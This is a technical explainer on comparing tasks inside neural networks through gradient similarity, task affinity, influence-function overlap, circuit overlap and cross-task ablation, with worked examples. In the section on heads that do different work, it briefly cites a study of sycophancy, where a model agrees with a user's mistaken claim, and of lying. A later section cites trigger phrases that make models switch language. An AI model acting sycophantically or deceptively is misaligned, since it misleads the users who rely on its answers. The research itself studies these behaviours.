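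Squaring also helps when a task contains many inputs. If one addition problem has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (−1, 0), the average is (0, 0), which suggests that addition uses no weights. The average of the squares is (1, 0). Avoiding this cancellation matters most after training, which tends to bring the average gradient on the training data close to zero. Some methods use averages of squared gradients as a numerical profile, or embedding, of a whole task.

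The disadvantage of squaring gradients is that squares are never negative, so even unrelated tasks have a fairly high cosine. Gradients made of independent, normally distributed random numbers with mean 0 have an expected cosine of 0, but squaring them raises it to about 1/3. The cosine is higher still if some weights have large gradients on every input. Subtracting the average profile over many tasks reduces this background similarity. Squaring also doesn't exclude the idle unit in the tripling and copying network.

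### Small gradients and rescaled weights

Choosing confident predictions, as QDG does, makes it more likely that the model has a working skill to find. It also makes the gradients small, and dividing them by their lengths magnifies whatever is left. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 95% and a single rival almost all the rest. Then

loss gradient ≈ 0.05 × (gradient of the rival's score − gradient of the right token's score)

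Normalizing the gradient removes the factor of 0.05, but the gradient still depends on which wrong answer is most likely. Two sentences that both require "are" can therefore have different gradients because the most likely wrong answer is "is" in one and "have" in the other. Taking the gradient of the difference between the scores of two fixed answers avoids this, and that gradient doesn't shrink just because the model becomes more confident.

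Random variation between inputs also lowers the cosines. Suppose every gradient for a task is the sum of a common part of length *s* and noise of length *n*, which points in an unrelated direction for each input. The cosine between two inputs is then about

*s*² / (*s*² + *n*²)

Michaud and colleagues simulated clustering with gradients of this kind. Their simulation looked most like their language model results when the noise was twice the size of the common part, which gives a cosine of only 0.2 between the gradients of two inputs that need the same skill. Averaging the gradients of 100 inputs for each half of a task would divide the noise by ten and raise the cosine between the halves to 0.96. Averaged gradients are therefore much more reliable than gradients from single inputs, as long as the common parts don't cancel in the average.

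Gradients also depend on how the network's weights are scaled. In a network with ReLU neurons, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. But it halves the gradients of the incoming weights and doubles those of the outgoing weights. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore give different distances between the same two tasks.

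The cosine between two tasks' gradients depends on how the network's weights are scaled. With two weights, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If rescaling one weight triples its gradient, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the cosine is 0.8. Comparing pairs of tasks within one network keeps the scale fixed, but weights with large gradients still dominate the cosine. Computing it separately for each layer, or dividing each weight's gradient by its typical size, shows whether the ranking of task pairs depends on those weights.

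### Evidence of a hierarchy

Fort and colleagues found traces of a hierarchy that the training labels didn't contain. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, until it labelled about 60% of new images correctly. The 100 classes belong to 20 broader categories of five classes each, but the network saw only the narrow labels. The researchers averaged the gradient similarity over pairs of images at four levels:

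- two images from the same class
- two images from different classes in the same broader category
- two images from different categories that are both living or both non-living
- two images from any two different classes, as a baseline

Gradient similarity was highest within a class, lower but above the baseline within a category, and still above the baseline within the living and non-living groups. A tree of classes would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't establish that the tree comes from shared computation, because related classes often look alike. Fort and colleagues found on other image sets that gradient similarity within a class falls as the raw images become less alike.

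The hierarchy was also temporary. As the classifier began to overfit, improving on its training images but not on new ones, all the similarities fell towards zero, even within a class. The same happened in a BERT language model trained to judge how one sentence relates to another. A network that has memorised its data may therefore show no task structure by this measure.

In Llama-2-7B, how close two sentences are in meaning is a poor predictor of how similar their gradients are. *GradientSpace* (2025) tests this on 500 pairs of sentences, judging closeness in meaning by the sentences' embeddings and comparing the gradients of a small set of weights added for further training.

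In *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) ran the most relevant test for language models, examining which grammatical rules a model treats as related. For example, English allows "anything" after both "not" and "if", and a model might learn these as separate word patterns or as one rule. They took their tasks from BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of minimal pairs grouped by grammatical phenomenon, and trained models with 27, 70 and 203 million weights on Wikipedia text.

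An ordinary sentence involves many rules at once, so its gradient mixes their effects. To reduce this mixing, Weber and colleagues subtracted the gradient for the ungrammatical sentence in each pair from the gradient for the grammatical one. They kept only the weights for which the difference exceeded a threshold. These were about 5% of weights on average but accounted for 81% of the gradient's total size. The subtraction, like other uses of minimal pairs, probably removes much of the trunk of a task tree.

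Weber and colleagues call their procedure similarity probing. They trained a copy of the model on each task using only the remaining differences, then tested every copy on all the tasks. They also compared the tasks' gradients by the Jaccard index of the weights they kept and by the cosine between the gradients.

For the largest model, the cosine had a correlation of 0.69 with the change in performance, compared with 0.39 for the Jaccard index. The product of the two measures had a correlation of 0.46, worse than the cosine alone. The cosine's high correlation is partly what the dot product formula predicts, because training used the same gradients. This correlation is good evidence that the approximation holds over up to 20 updates, but weaker evidence that cosines measure shared computation.

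The comparison with grammar is more independent. In the largest model, the table of cosines had a correlation of 0.44 with a table of whether two tasks belong to the same grammatical phenomenon, but only 0.18 with the overlap in vocabulary. Generalization within phenomena was stronger in larger models. Related tasks may still have similar sentence templates, which the vocabulary comparison wouldn't detect.

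Not every phenomenon formed a group. The tasks on agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") helped one another, while the tasks on binding (what words like "himself" can refer to) barely affected one another. The tasks on filler-gap dependencies, as in "what did she buy", split into groups, with tasks helping others in their own group but harming those in other groups. Their average effect was close to zero, as it was for binding, but the effects varied far more. A tree built from signed cosines would put the opposed groups far apart, even though the harm suggests that they depend on some of the same weights.

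The pattern of similarities appeared within the first passes through the training data and remained stable across nine checkpoints while growing stronger. Each task came to involve more weights, and the overlap between tasks generally grew, but gradient directions became more alike mainly between tasks testing the same phenomenon. Counting shared weights alone would therefore have missed part of how the tasks became grouped.

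### Task-affinity grouping

Engineers who train one network for several purposes want to know which tasks help one another. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, answer this by measuring the effects of updates during training. At a given step, they update the shared weights using only task A, then record the loss on task B:

affinity of A for B = 1 − (loss on B after the update / loss on B before it)

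A positive affinity means that the update helped B. The method averages the affinities over training and groups tasks that help one another. In the tripling and copying network, the update on tripling gives an affinity for copying of 1 − 0.245/0.125 = −0.96.

Affinity depends on direction, which seems to make it suitable for detecting when one task contains another. But the dot product formula suggests a simpler reason for the asymmetry:

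affinity of A for B ≈ ε × *g*(A) · *g*(B) / loss on B

The dot product is the same in both directions. Suppose it is 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the losses are 1 on A and 0.1 on B. The affinity of A for B is 0.5, and the affinity of B for A is 0.05. For small steps, the asymmetry comes from which task has the lower loss, so it is not evidence of containment.

Fifty and colleagues tested the method on nine facial attributes and on five tasks involving indoor scenes. It chose better groups than gradient cosines did for the faces, and equally good ones for the scenes. It chose the face groups 22 times faster than an earlier method that trains many networks. They also used affinity to choose one training partner for each of the nine attributes. This picked the best partner for two attributes and the worst for one. No task had an especially high or low affinity for that last attribute.

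The affinities changed during training. All the tasks helped one another about equally at the start, perhaps because the network was learning general features of faces, and later became more specialized. Groups chosen using affinities from only the first quarter of training beat random groups by 3.67%, compared with 5.13% for groups chosen using the whole run. A tree built from an early checkpoint might therefore show little beyond what all the tasks share.

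The best groups also changed with the learning rate and batch size, which are training settings rather than properties of the tasks. Groups that were best at twice the original learning rate were up to 3.21% less accurate at the original rate. Fifty and colleagues warn against reading affinity as "task similarity", particularly for tasks that involve sensitive traits such as race or religion.

Repeated updates take a lot of computation when there are many tasks. *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (2023) notes that earlier approaches handle only a few tasks, and tries to predict affinities instead. *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024) computes gradients once, at the starting weights, then fits a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict the task labels from those gradients. This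 avoids training a network on each combination of tasks. The estimate presumably works best when training doesn't change the weights much.

### Comparing the training data behind two tasks

Instead of comparing two tasks' gradients with each other, a researcher can compare each of them with the gradients of many training documents. If the same documents help with both tasks, the network probably learned them in related ways. The usual score comes from influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a task would change if training gave one document slightly more weight:

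influence of document *z* on task A = *g*(A)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

*H* is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse estimates how far the document would move the weights once training had converged again. With this sign, a positive score means the document lowers the loss on A. Scoring every document gives one list per task, and the correlation between two tasks' lists is their influence overlap.

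The Hessian also compensates for the scaling of the weights. In the earlier example, rescaling one weight tripled its gradient and changed a cosine from 0 to 0.8. The same rescaling multiplies that weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian by 9. If the Hessian was originally the identity, the corrected product is (3 × 3)/9 + (1 × −1)/1, which is 0 again.

Influence overlap is closely related to gradient similarity. If the document gradients average to zero and their covariance matrix is roughly proportional to the Hessian, the correlation between two lists is approximately

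*g*(A)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(B) / √(*g*(A)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(A) × *g*(B)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(B))

This is a cosine that includes the scaling correction. Researchers can also help explain a high similarity by reading the documents at the top of both lists.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, computed such lists for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they scored 5 million training documents on 80 questions. Half the questions were factual. The other half required the smaller model to do two-step arithmetic or find the slope of a line, and the larger model to find a slope or solve a linear equation.

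Questions of the same mathematical type often had correlated lists, whereas most factual questions didn't. Control questions that looked mathematical but required no reasoning mostly showed no correlation either. This supports the view that the correlations reflect a shared procedure, although Ruis and colleagues found that some came from how the model laid out its reasoning steps. The highly ranked documents for slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope or contained code that calculated one.

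Different types of mathematical question mostly had uncorrelated lists. Finding a slope requires subtraction and division, so in a task tree we might expect it to join two-step arithmetic before it joins questions about facts. Instead, the measure separated the tasks but gave little evidence of branches connecting them. Code was influential for all the mathematical tasks, which may be a sign of a common source that the correlations did not capture.

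Several limits of the experiment could hide a hierarchy. Ruis and colleagues scored influence only through the MLP weights and treated attention as fixed, although attention handles much of the movement of numbers in arithmetic. They also used a sample of the training data. The size of a correlation matters more than its statistical significance here, because with 5 million independent documents, a correlation of only 0.0025 would give a *p*-value of about 4 in 100 million.

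How a researcher compares the lists can also change the result. *ICONS* (2025), a method for selecting training data, avoids comparing raw scores because their scale may differ between tasks. It ranks the documents within each task, then counts the tasks in which each document ranks above a threshold. An overall difference in scale doesn't affect a correlation, but a few documents with very high scores can dominate it. Computing the correlation between ranks, or the Jaccard index of the top documents, would check for this.

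All of this assumes that influence scores identify documents that matter. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by training GPT-2-style models with and without the documents that contain a particular grammatical construction or fact. Using only the test sentences that the model with those documents got right and the other got wrong, they checked whether influence scores picked out the documents. They compared three approximations because the inverse Hessian can't be computed exactly at this scale. On average, the highly ranked documents were relevant, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact. How often they did, and how the others were relevant, varied with the setting.

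Two tasks could therefore have similar lists because their test sentences share something incidental to the tasks, such as wording. Sindlinger and colleagues also scored each document by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on an incorrect counterpart. Correlating these differences between tasks would remove much of the effect of wording, but also part of the trunk.

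## Measuring the overlap of two tasks' circuits

Researchers can find a circuit for each task and measure how much the circuits overlap. They score every unit on each task, keep the highest-scoring units for each, and compare the two sets. This is more direct than using gradients, which show what further training would change, because that can differ from what the trained network uses to produce its answers.

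### Scoring the units

Activation patching gives the most direct scores. It replaces a unit's activation on one input of a minimal pair with its activation on the other, and it requires a separate run for each unit. This is practical for the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, but slow for the model's 32,491 connections.

Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the scores at once. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe the version for connections. A connection leads from one component to a later one, which reads the first one's output from the residual stream:

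score = (earlier component's output on the altered prompt − its output on the original prompt) · (gradient of the loss with respect to the later component's input)

Scoring every connection on one minimal pair takes two ordinary runs of the network and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients.

The estimate can fail badly because a gradient describes only small changes. Suppose a unit's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and the output equals this activation up to a maximum of 1. Patching the unit lowers the output from 1 to 0. But when the activation is 3, a small change in it doesn't change the output, so the gradient and the score are both zero.

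Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. With five blends, the unit's activation might be 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the other four, so the average is 0.2. The estimated change is 0.2 × (0 − 3) = −0.6, closer to the true value of −1. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, these scores had a correlation above 0.8 with activation patching scores, and plain attribution patching always had a lower correlation.

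### Choosing which units to keep

Researchers usually rank units by the absolute value of their scores, so that units that work against the right answer also count. They may then keep a fixed share, such as the top 10%. If the units are connections, they also have to remove dead ends, such as a connection from a component that receives nothing from the rest of the circuit.

Removing dead ends can empty a circuit. When Hanna and colleagues used plain attribution patching to select 100 or 200 connections for verb agreement, this step removed all of them. The method had given too low a score to the connection from the input to the first MLP block, which the other methods ranked highly. An empty circuit shares no connections with any other, so this error would make verb agreement look unrelated to every other task.

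Another option is to fix performance instead of size, by keeping the smallest circuit that preserves, say, 85% of the network's performance on the task. The circuits then differ in size, which limits how high their Jaccard index can be. If one circuit has 200 connections and another has 1,000, the index can't exceed 0.2, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

### Three measures and an example

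The Jaccard index is the most common measure of overlap. A variant divides by the size of the smaller circuit instead of the size of the union, so it reaches 1 whenever one circuit contains the other:

intersection over the smaller set = units in both circuits / units in the smaller circuit

A third measure avoids the cutoff. The researcher builds a profile of each task by listing the effect of ablating each unit in the network, then takes the cosine between the two profiles.

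Suppose a network does four tasks. A and B are arithmetic tasks, and C and D are agreement tasks. Each uses six units: two that all four tasks use, two that only its own pair uses, and two that no other task uses. A and B share four of the eight units they use between them, so their Jaccard index is 0.5. A and C share two of ten, so theirs is 0.2. Now suppose all four tasks share twenty units instead of two, and that every unit has the same effect on each task that uses it.

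| Measure | Two common units: same pair | Two common units: different pairs | Twenty common units: same pair | Twenty common units: different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Intersection over the smaller set | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Cosine between profiles | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Cosine after subtracting the mean profile | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

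The larger common core doesn't change the order of the distances, but a lower error rate is enough to hide that order. Suppose the researcher's method misses the two units that only A and B use and adds two irrelevant ones to A's circuit. A then looks as far from B as from C. This takes two errors among six units with the small core, but two among 24 with the large one.

Some cores are large. In Llama-3.2-3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds 17 components that belong to the circuits of all the tasks compared. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks, half of the model's total. The other three are attention heads. One mostly attends to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attend to the relevant words whatever the task.

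One way to remove the core's influence is to subtract the mean profile over all tasks, as in the last row of the table. This sets the common units to zero, so their number no longer matters. *CASS* (2026) makes a similar correction before selecting units. It ranks attention heads by how far their contribution to a task exceeds their average contribution over all tasks, then compares the top 20%. The overlap is low for many pairs of tasks and moderate for coding and mathematics. Like the earlier corrections of this kind, subtracting the mean also removes the trunk of the task tree, so it is best to report the overlap with and without the correction.

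### Units that matter more for one task than another

The cosine can also distinguish tasks whose circuits contain the same units. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared three tasks in GPT-2 small: continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. The sequences were spread over short sentences, such as a list of people and their birth months. Starting from the whole network, they ablated one component at a time and discarded it if at least 80% of the performance remained. They swept back and forth through the layers until they could discard nothing more.

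The three circuits shared several important attention heads. The table shows how much performance fell when the researchers removed each head from the circuit. Head 4.4 is head 4 in layer 4, counting from 0.

| Attention head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 19% | no figure |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

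Four of the heads matter for all three tasks, so a Jaccard index for those heads would be 1 for every pair of tasks, even though the heads' effects differ. If we count head 1.5 as zero for months, the cosine is 0.94 between numerals and number words, 0.90 between numerals and months, and 0.88 between number words and months. That order seems sensible, but without head 1.5, numerals are about equally close to number words and to months. Five heads chosen for their importance are also far too few for a reliable profile.

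A component with a very large effect on every task raises the cosine, just as a large common core does. Ablating the MLP block in layer 9 reduced performance by more than 90% on all three tasks, so including that block would bring all three cosines closer to 1.

Lan and colleagues also studied what the components do. Head 4.4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence, head 7.11 brings this information to the last token, and head 9.1 attends to the most recent member. They believe the MLP block in layer 9 then does most of the computation that finds the next member. The evidence that these components have the same role on all three tasks is a stronger sign of shared computation than overlap alone. Lan and colleagues found a similar group of components in Llama-2-7B.

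### The overlap expected by chance

Two random sets of units also overlap. If each set contains a fraction *p* of all the units, they share a fraction *p*² on average, and their union contains 2*p* − *p*². The expected Jaccard index is therefore approximately

chance level = *p* / (2 − *p*)

For two sets containing fractions *p* and *q* of the units, the chance level for intersection over union is *pq*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*). This is about 0.05 when each set contains 10% of the units and 0.0005 when each contains 0.1%, the share that Han and colleagues use. The chance level for intersection over the smaller set is the fraction of units in the larger set, so a circuit with 40% of the units will contain about 40% of any smaller random circuit.

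The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each possible overlap. If two circuits have *n* and *K* units out of *N*, the probability that they share exactly *k* is

(ways to choose *k* of the *K* units) × (ways to choose *n* − *k* of the other *N* − *K*) / (ways to choose *n* of all *N*)

Hanna and colleagues test whether an overlap is statistically significant by adding up the probabilities of the observed overlap and every larger overlap. In a network with millions of units, however, even a slight excess over chance is significant, so the test can't show which of two pairs of tasks is closer.

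The test also assumes that every unit is equally likely to be in a circuit. Real circuits often concentrate in certain layers. Suppose two circuits each contain 10% of a network's units, all in the same half of its layers. Within those layers, each circuit contains 20% of the units, so the chance level is 0.11 instead of 0.05. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) therefore also compares the observed overlap with that of random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer. Overlap above this baseline is better evidence that the tasks share particular units.

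### The overlap of a task with itself

An upper limit is just as important, because two circuits for the same task rarely match perfectly. A split-half comparison of each task's data estimates this ceiling. The researcher can then place the overlap between two tasks on a scale from chance to the ceiling:

rescaled overlap = (overlap − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

Suppose the overlap between two tasks is 0.30 and the chance level is 0.05. If the ceiling is 0.80, the rescaled overlap is 0.33, which suggests that the tasks differ substantially. If the ceiling is only 0.35, the rescaled overlap is 0.83, and the two tasks' circuits differ only slightly more than two circuits for the same task do. The split-half results of Feldhus and colleagues in Qwen and Gemma suggest that both situations are realistic.

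Circuits found from half the data are noisier than circuits found from all of it, which lowers the ceiling. Using half of each task's data to measure the overlap between tasks as well makes the comparison fair. If the two tasks have different ceilings, their average is a reasonable choice.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) found circuits by training a mask, a list of on/off switches for the network's activations. They repeated this for one task on the same data with five random seeds and got an overlap of 1.0. This shows that their training procedure is stable, but not that different examples of the task would give the same circuit.

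### What the comparisons found

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) made the best-known comparison of two circuits in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared the circuits for indirect object identification and Colored Objects, a task in which the prompt describes three objects of different colours and the network must name the colour of one. Both tasks require the network to pick one word from several candidates in the prompt. The researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that limits the effect of a change to one route through the network. They started with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards to the heads that feed them, keeping the top 2% at each stage.

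In GPT-2 Medium, 25 of the 32 heads in either circuit were in both, which gives the 78% mentioned earlier. Four heads were only in the indirect object circuit: three inhibition heads, which signal the positions later heads shouldn't attend to, and one that makes the repeated name less likely. The other three were only in the Colored Objects circuit and gather information about the object the question asks about. Random sets of 29 and 28 heads from the model's 384 would have only about two in common.

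Merullo and colleagues also examined two less similar tasks, predicting a valid end year for an event and naming a country's capital. They report overlaps of 17% to 25% with the first two circuits, but these figures are shares of the smaller circuit. The corresponding Jaccard indices are about 0.07 to 0.10, so the contrast with 0.78 is larger than the percentages suggest. The comparison is rough because only the circuits for these two tasks include MLP blocks.

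Hanna and colleagues compared nine tasks in GPT-2 small. Three were versions of the end-year task, using years, prices or a sequence of numbers. Two others were naming a capital's country and naming a country's capital. For each task, they used the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with 58 million weights to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They counted individual activations. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, counted individual weights instead. They trained masks that kept 5% of GPT-2's weights for tasks on grammar, categories and behaviour such as risk aversion.

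The table puts these results on the same scale, with the percentages from Ge and colleagues converted to Jaccard indices. The chance levels assume that every unit is equally likely to be in a circuit.

| Study | Units | Most closely related tasks | Other pairs | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | Attention heads (and MLP blocks in two circuits) | 0.78 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.04 for the related pair |
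| Hanna and colleagues | Components | 0.6 or more | At least about 0.25 | Depends on circuit size |
| Hanna and colleagues | Connections | About 0.4 | Often 0.05–0.15 | 0.005 for 300 connections |
| Mondorf and colleagues | Activations | 0.36–0.42 | Mostly 0.20–0.30 | 0.07–0.24 |
| Ge and colleagues | Weights | Not clearly higher | 0.07–0.10 | 0.03 |

Chance levels vary widely for Mondorf and colleagues because their circuits differ in size. The circuit for copying kept 13% of the activations, while the largest circuit, for "prepend", kept 39%. Prepend takes two strings and puts the second one first. Two random sets that each contain 39% of the activations would have an index of 0.24, so an index of 0.20 to 0.30 between two circuits that large would be weak evidence of shared computation. The index for copying and prepending can't exceed 0.34, however closely the two operations are related.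 The overlap among reversing, swapping and shifting is more convincing, since all three rearrange the symbols of one string and any two of their circuits share about 60% of the smaller one.

Ge and colleagues found that circuits for different tasks shared 13% to 18% of their weights, compared with 5% by chance. All the tasks therefore have something in common, but the narrow range shows little sign of a hierarchy. Even two nearly identical tasks on agreement between determiners and nouns sometimes overlapped no more than unrelated ones. Without a split-half comparison, we can't tell whether the network handles these two tasks differently or the masks are noisy. The contrast with chance was weaker for larger circuits. When the masks kept 50% of the weights, three tasks shared 58% to 61%, compared with 50% by chance.

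Together, these studies show that overlap can separate close variants of a task from unrelated tasks. They give much less evidence for the levels of similarity in between, which a task tree would also need.

### The same task in two languages

A high overlap may be due to shared vocabulary, and comparing languages helps to rule this out. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested indirect object identification in English and Chinese on BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. They measured each head's contribution to the residual stream on 50 sentences in each language and recorded how often it exceeded a threshold. This gives a profile of the heads for each language without requiring minimal pairs.

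The correlation was 0.72 between the English and Chinese profiles, and 0.48 between the English profile and the profile for another English task, putting verbs in the past tense. In this comparison, which heads mattered depended more on the task than on the language. But the researchers translated the Chinese sentences from the English ones, so the shared sentence structure may account for part of the higher correlation. Many heads that the two English tasks share were also important for the Chinese task. These may be general-purpose heads, which a method without minimal pairs is more likely to find.

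For the past tense, the researchers used a different multilingual model, Qwen2-0.5B. English changes the form of the verb, as in "walk" and "walked", but Chinese does not. One head copied the verb in both languages, while another promoted past-tense forms and was frequently active only in English. Some MLP blocks also helped change the verb's form, but only in English. We would expect this if the two tasks share a step and English then adds one of its own. But the model's first choice was correct on only 26% of the Chinese prompts, so the Chinese circuit is less certain.

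Zhang and colleagues then compared two models with the same design, one trained only on English and the other only on Chinese. Both performed indirect object identification in largely the same steps, using heads with similar roles. But separate networks have no units in common, so they can't share computation in the sense used here. Similar roles alone therefore don't establish that two tasks share units, since one network could contain two copies of the same procedure and use each for a different task.

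### Connections give a sharper contrast than components

Hanna and colleagues found that unrelated tasks overlap much less in their connections than in their components. Part of the difference arises because GPT-2 small has only 156 components, so circuits can share many of them by chance. A circuit with a few hundred connections can easily involve 60 components, and two random sets of 60 would have an index of about 0.24 on average.

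Two tasks can also use the same components but connect them differently. Naming a category, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", had a component overlap of 0.58 with naming a capital's country. The researchers suggest that both tasks require the network to retrieve a property of a given word. However, the connection overlap for this pair was not especially high. Feldhus and colleagues also found that components overlapped more than connections in judging tasks.

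For a task tree, connections are probably the better choice. Closely related tasks overlapped at least about three times as much as typical unrelated pairs when counting connections, but only a little more than twice the minimum when counting components. But there are far more connections to score, and their scores are noisier, so the split-half ceiling is especially important.

Neither count weights units by importance. Hanna and colleagues found a circuit for indirect object identification that contained at least 90% of the components in a circuit worked out by hand, yet preserved none of the network's performance. A single missing connection can break a circuit. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each connection by its score. They also warn that moderate overlap is a poor guide to whether one task's circuit can perform another task, so this needs a separate test.

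### When the same head does different work

An attention head can be important for two tasks and still do different work in each, because its output depends on which tokens it attends to and what information those tokens carry. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines a head that puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and the rest could serve other purposes. If one task depends on the head's attention to the previous token and another on something else it does, the head still adds to the overlap count.

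*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* checks whether the heads important for both sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken claim) and lying have a similar effect in each. For each of these heads, it measures the cosine similarity between the directions in which the head writes to the residual stream on the two tasks. A high cosine suggests that the effect is similar, but it needs a baseline, because a head may write in a similar direction on almost any input.

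Counting finer units, such as neurons, features or the separate inputs to each head, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Each unit is more likely to correspond to a single operation, but there are more units to score and more ways for noise to lower the overlap.

The opposite error is also possible, since a circuit may omit a head that the network could use for the task. In GPT-2 Medium, the three inhibition heads from the indirect object circuit were also active on Colored Objects, but they attended to the right and wrong colours alike, and replacing their activations slightly improved the answer. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads, and the head that makes the repeated name less likely, to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect object circuit.

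These four heads therefore perform a function that would help with both tasks, although the unmodified network benefits from it in only one. Leaving them out of the Colored Objects circuit is correct if we want to identify the parts the network currently relies on, but would be misleading if we want to know which parts a little more training might bring into use.

### Backup units and larger models

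Ablation can miss redundant units that both tasks use. Suppose two heads can each copy the answer to the end of the prompt, and the second takes over whenever the first fails. Ablating either head alone doesn't change the output, so both heads score zero on every task, even if all the tasks depend on the pair.

Removing units one after another, as Lan and colleagues do, leads to a different error. Once the researcher has removed one of the heads, the other becomes essential and stays in the circuit. If the order of removal differs between tasks, the two circuits may keep different heads. Their measured overlap for this step would then be zero, although both tasks rely on the same pair. Using the same order for every task avoids some of these mismatches. Ablating small groups of heads with similar roles can reveal the pair, but testing every group is impractical.

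In larger versions of GPT-2, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in each of their two main tasks. The two lists had five heads in common in GPT-2 Large, for a Jaccard index of 0.33, and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of GPT-2 XL's top ten heads for indirect objects had the same kind of role on Colored Objects. Redundancy may explain these results. The researchers suggest that a larger network has more routes to the same result, so two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads.

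These figures aren't directly comparable with the 78% in GPT-2 Medium, which covers three stages of the circuit and more heads. Ten heads are also a smaller share of the total in a larger model. Comparing full profiles would show whether the two tasks in GPT-2 XL use the same heads to different degrees or depend on separate ones.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports the opposite trend for models that switch to French or German when a trigger appears in the prompt. The Jaccard index between the top ten heads for the two triggers is 0.18 in a model with 1 billion weights, 0.33 with 8 billion and 0.43 with 24 billion. The trends may differ because the two triggers are much more alike than the tasks that Merullo and colleagues compared. Both trends also rest on little evidence. The three values here correspond to three, five and six shared heads, so the two larger models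 differ by only one shared head.

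## Ablating one task's circuit and testing the other task

Researchers test whether two tasks depend on each other's circuits by intervening on one task's circuit and measuring performance on the other, because overlap alone doesn't establish dependence. They can do this in two ways.

Cross-task ablation tests whether task B needs task A's circuit. The researcher ablates A's circuit, leaves the rest of the network running normally, and measures

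damage to B = accuracy on B before the ablation − accuracy on B after it

Cross-task faithfulness tests whether A's circuit is enough for B. The researcher ablates everything outside A's circuit and measures how much of the performance on B remains:

faithfulness on B = (score with only A's circuit working − score with nothing working) / (score of the intact network − score with nothing working)

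"With nothing working" usually means that every unit is set to the value it has when the network runs on the altered input of the minimal pair. Kisako and colleagues scored their circuits for sums and grammar this way.

The two tests can disagree, so it helps to run both:

| Ablating A's circuit | A's circuit alone | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Damages B | Performs B | B relies on A's circuit and needs little else |
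| Damages B | Fails on B | The tasks share essential units, but B also needs units of its own |
| Leaves B intact | Performs B | The network has a second route for B |
| Leaves B intact | Fails on B | The tasks are largely separate |

### From a table of results to a distance

Testing every circuit on every task gives a square table. Here is an imaginary one for cross-task ablation, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

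| Circuit ablated | Addition | Subtraction | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| Subtraction | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Verb agreement | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The columns have different scales, since even a task's own circuit does more damage on addition than on verb agreement. Dividing each entry by the damage from the tested task's own circuit corrects for this:

relative damage to B = damage to B from A's circuit / damage to B from B's circuit

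distance = 1 − average of the relative damage in the two directions

The relative damage is 60/60 = 1 from addition to subtraction and 40/80 = 0.5 from subtraction to addition, so the distance between them is 0.25. Verb agreement is at a distance of 0.84 from addition and 0.82 from subtraction. The same formula works for faithfulness. If ablating a task's own circuit barely damages that task, the ratio is meaningless and the researcher has to leave the task out.

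Averaging the two scores hides the difference between 1 and 0.5. That difference could mean that addition's circuit contains subtraction's, or only that addition's circuit is larger. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit for naming categories had a faithfulness of 0.61 on naming a capital's country, while the circuit for naming a capital's country had a faithfulness of only 0.20 on naming categories. They attribute the difference to size, because the category circuit is much larger and also did moderately well on verb agreement.

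The same experiment shows why measuring overlap can't replace these tests. The two circuits have a component overlap of 0.58. The circuits for two versions of the end-year task, one with prices and one with number sequences, have a similar overlap of 0.64, yet each of these performed the other's task well. Across all pairs, the correlation between faithfulness and component overlap was 0.86, so the problem is mainly with moderate overlaps like these.

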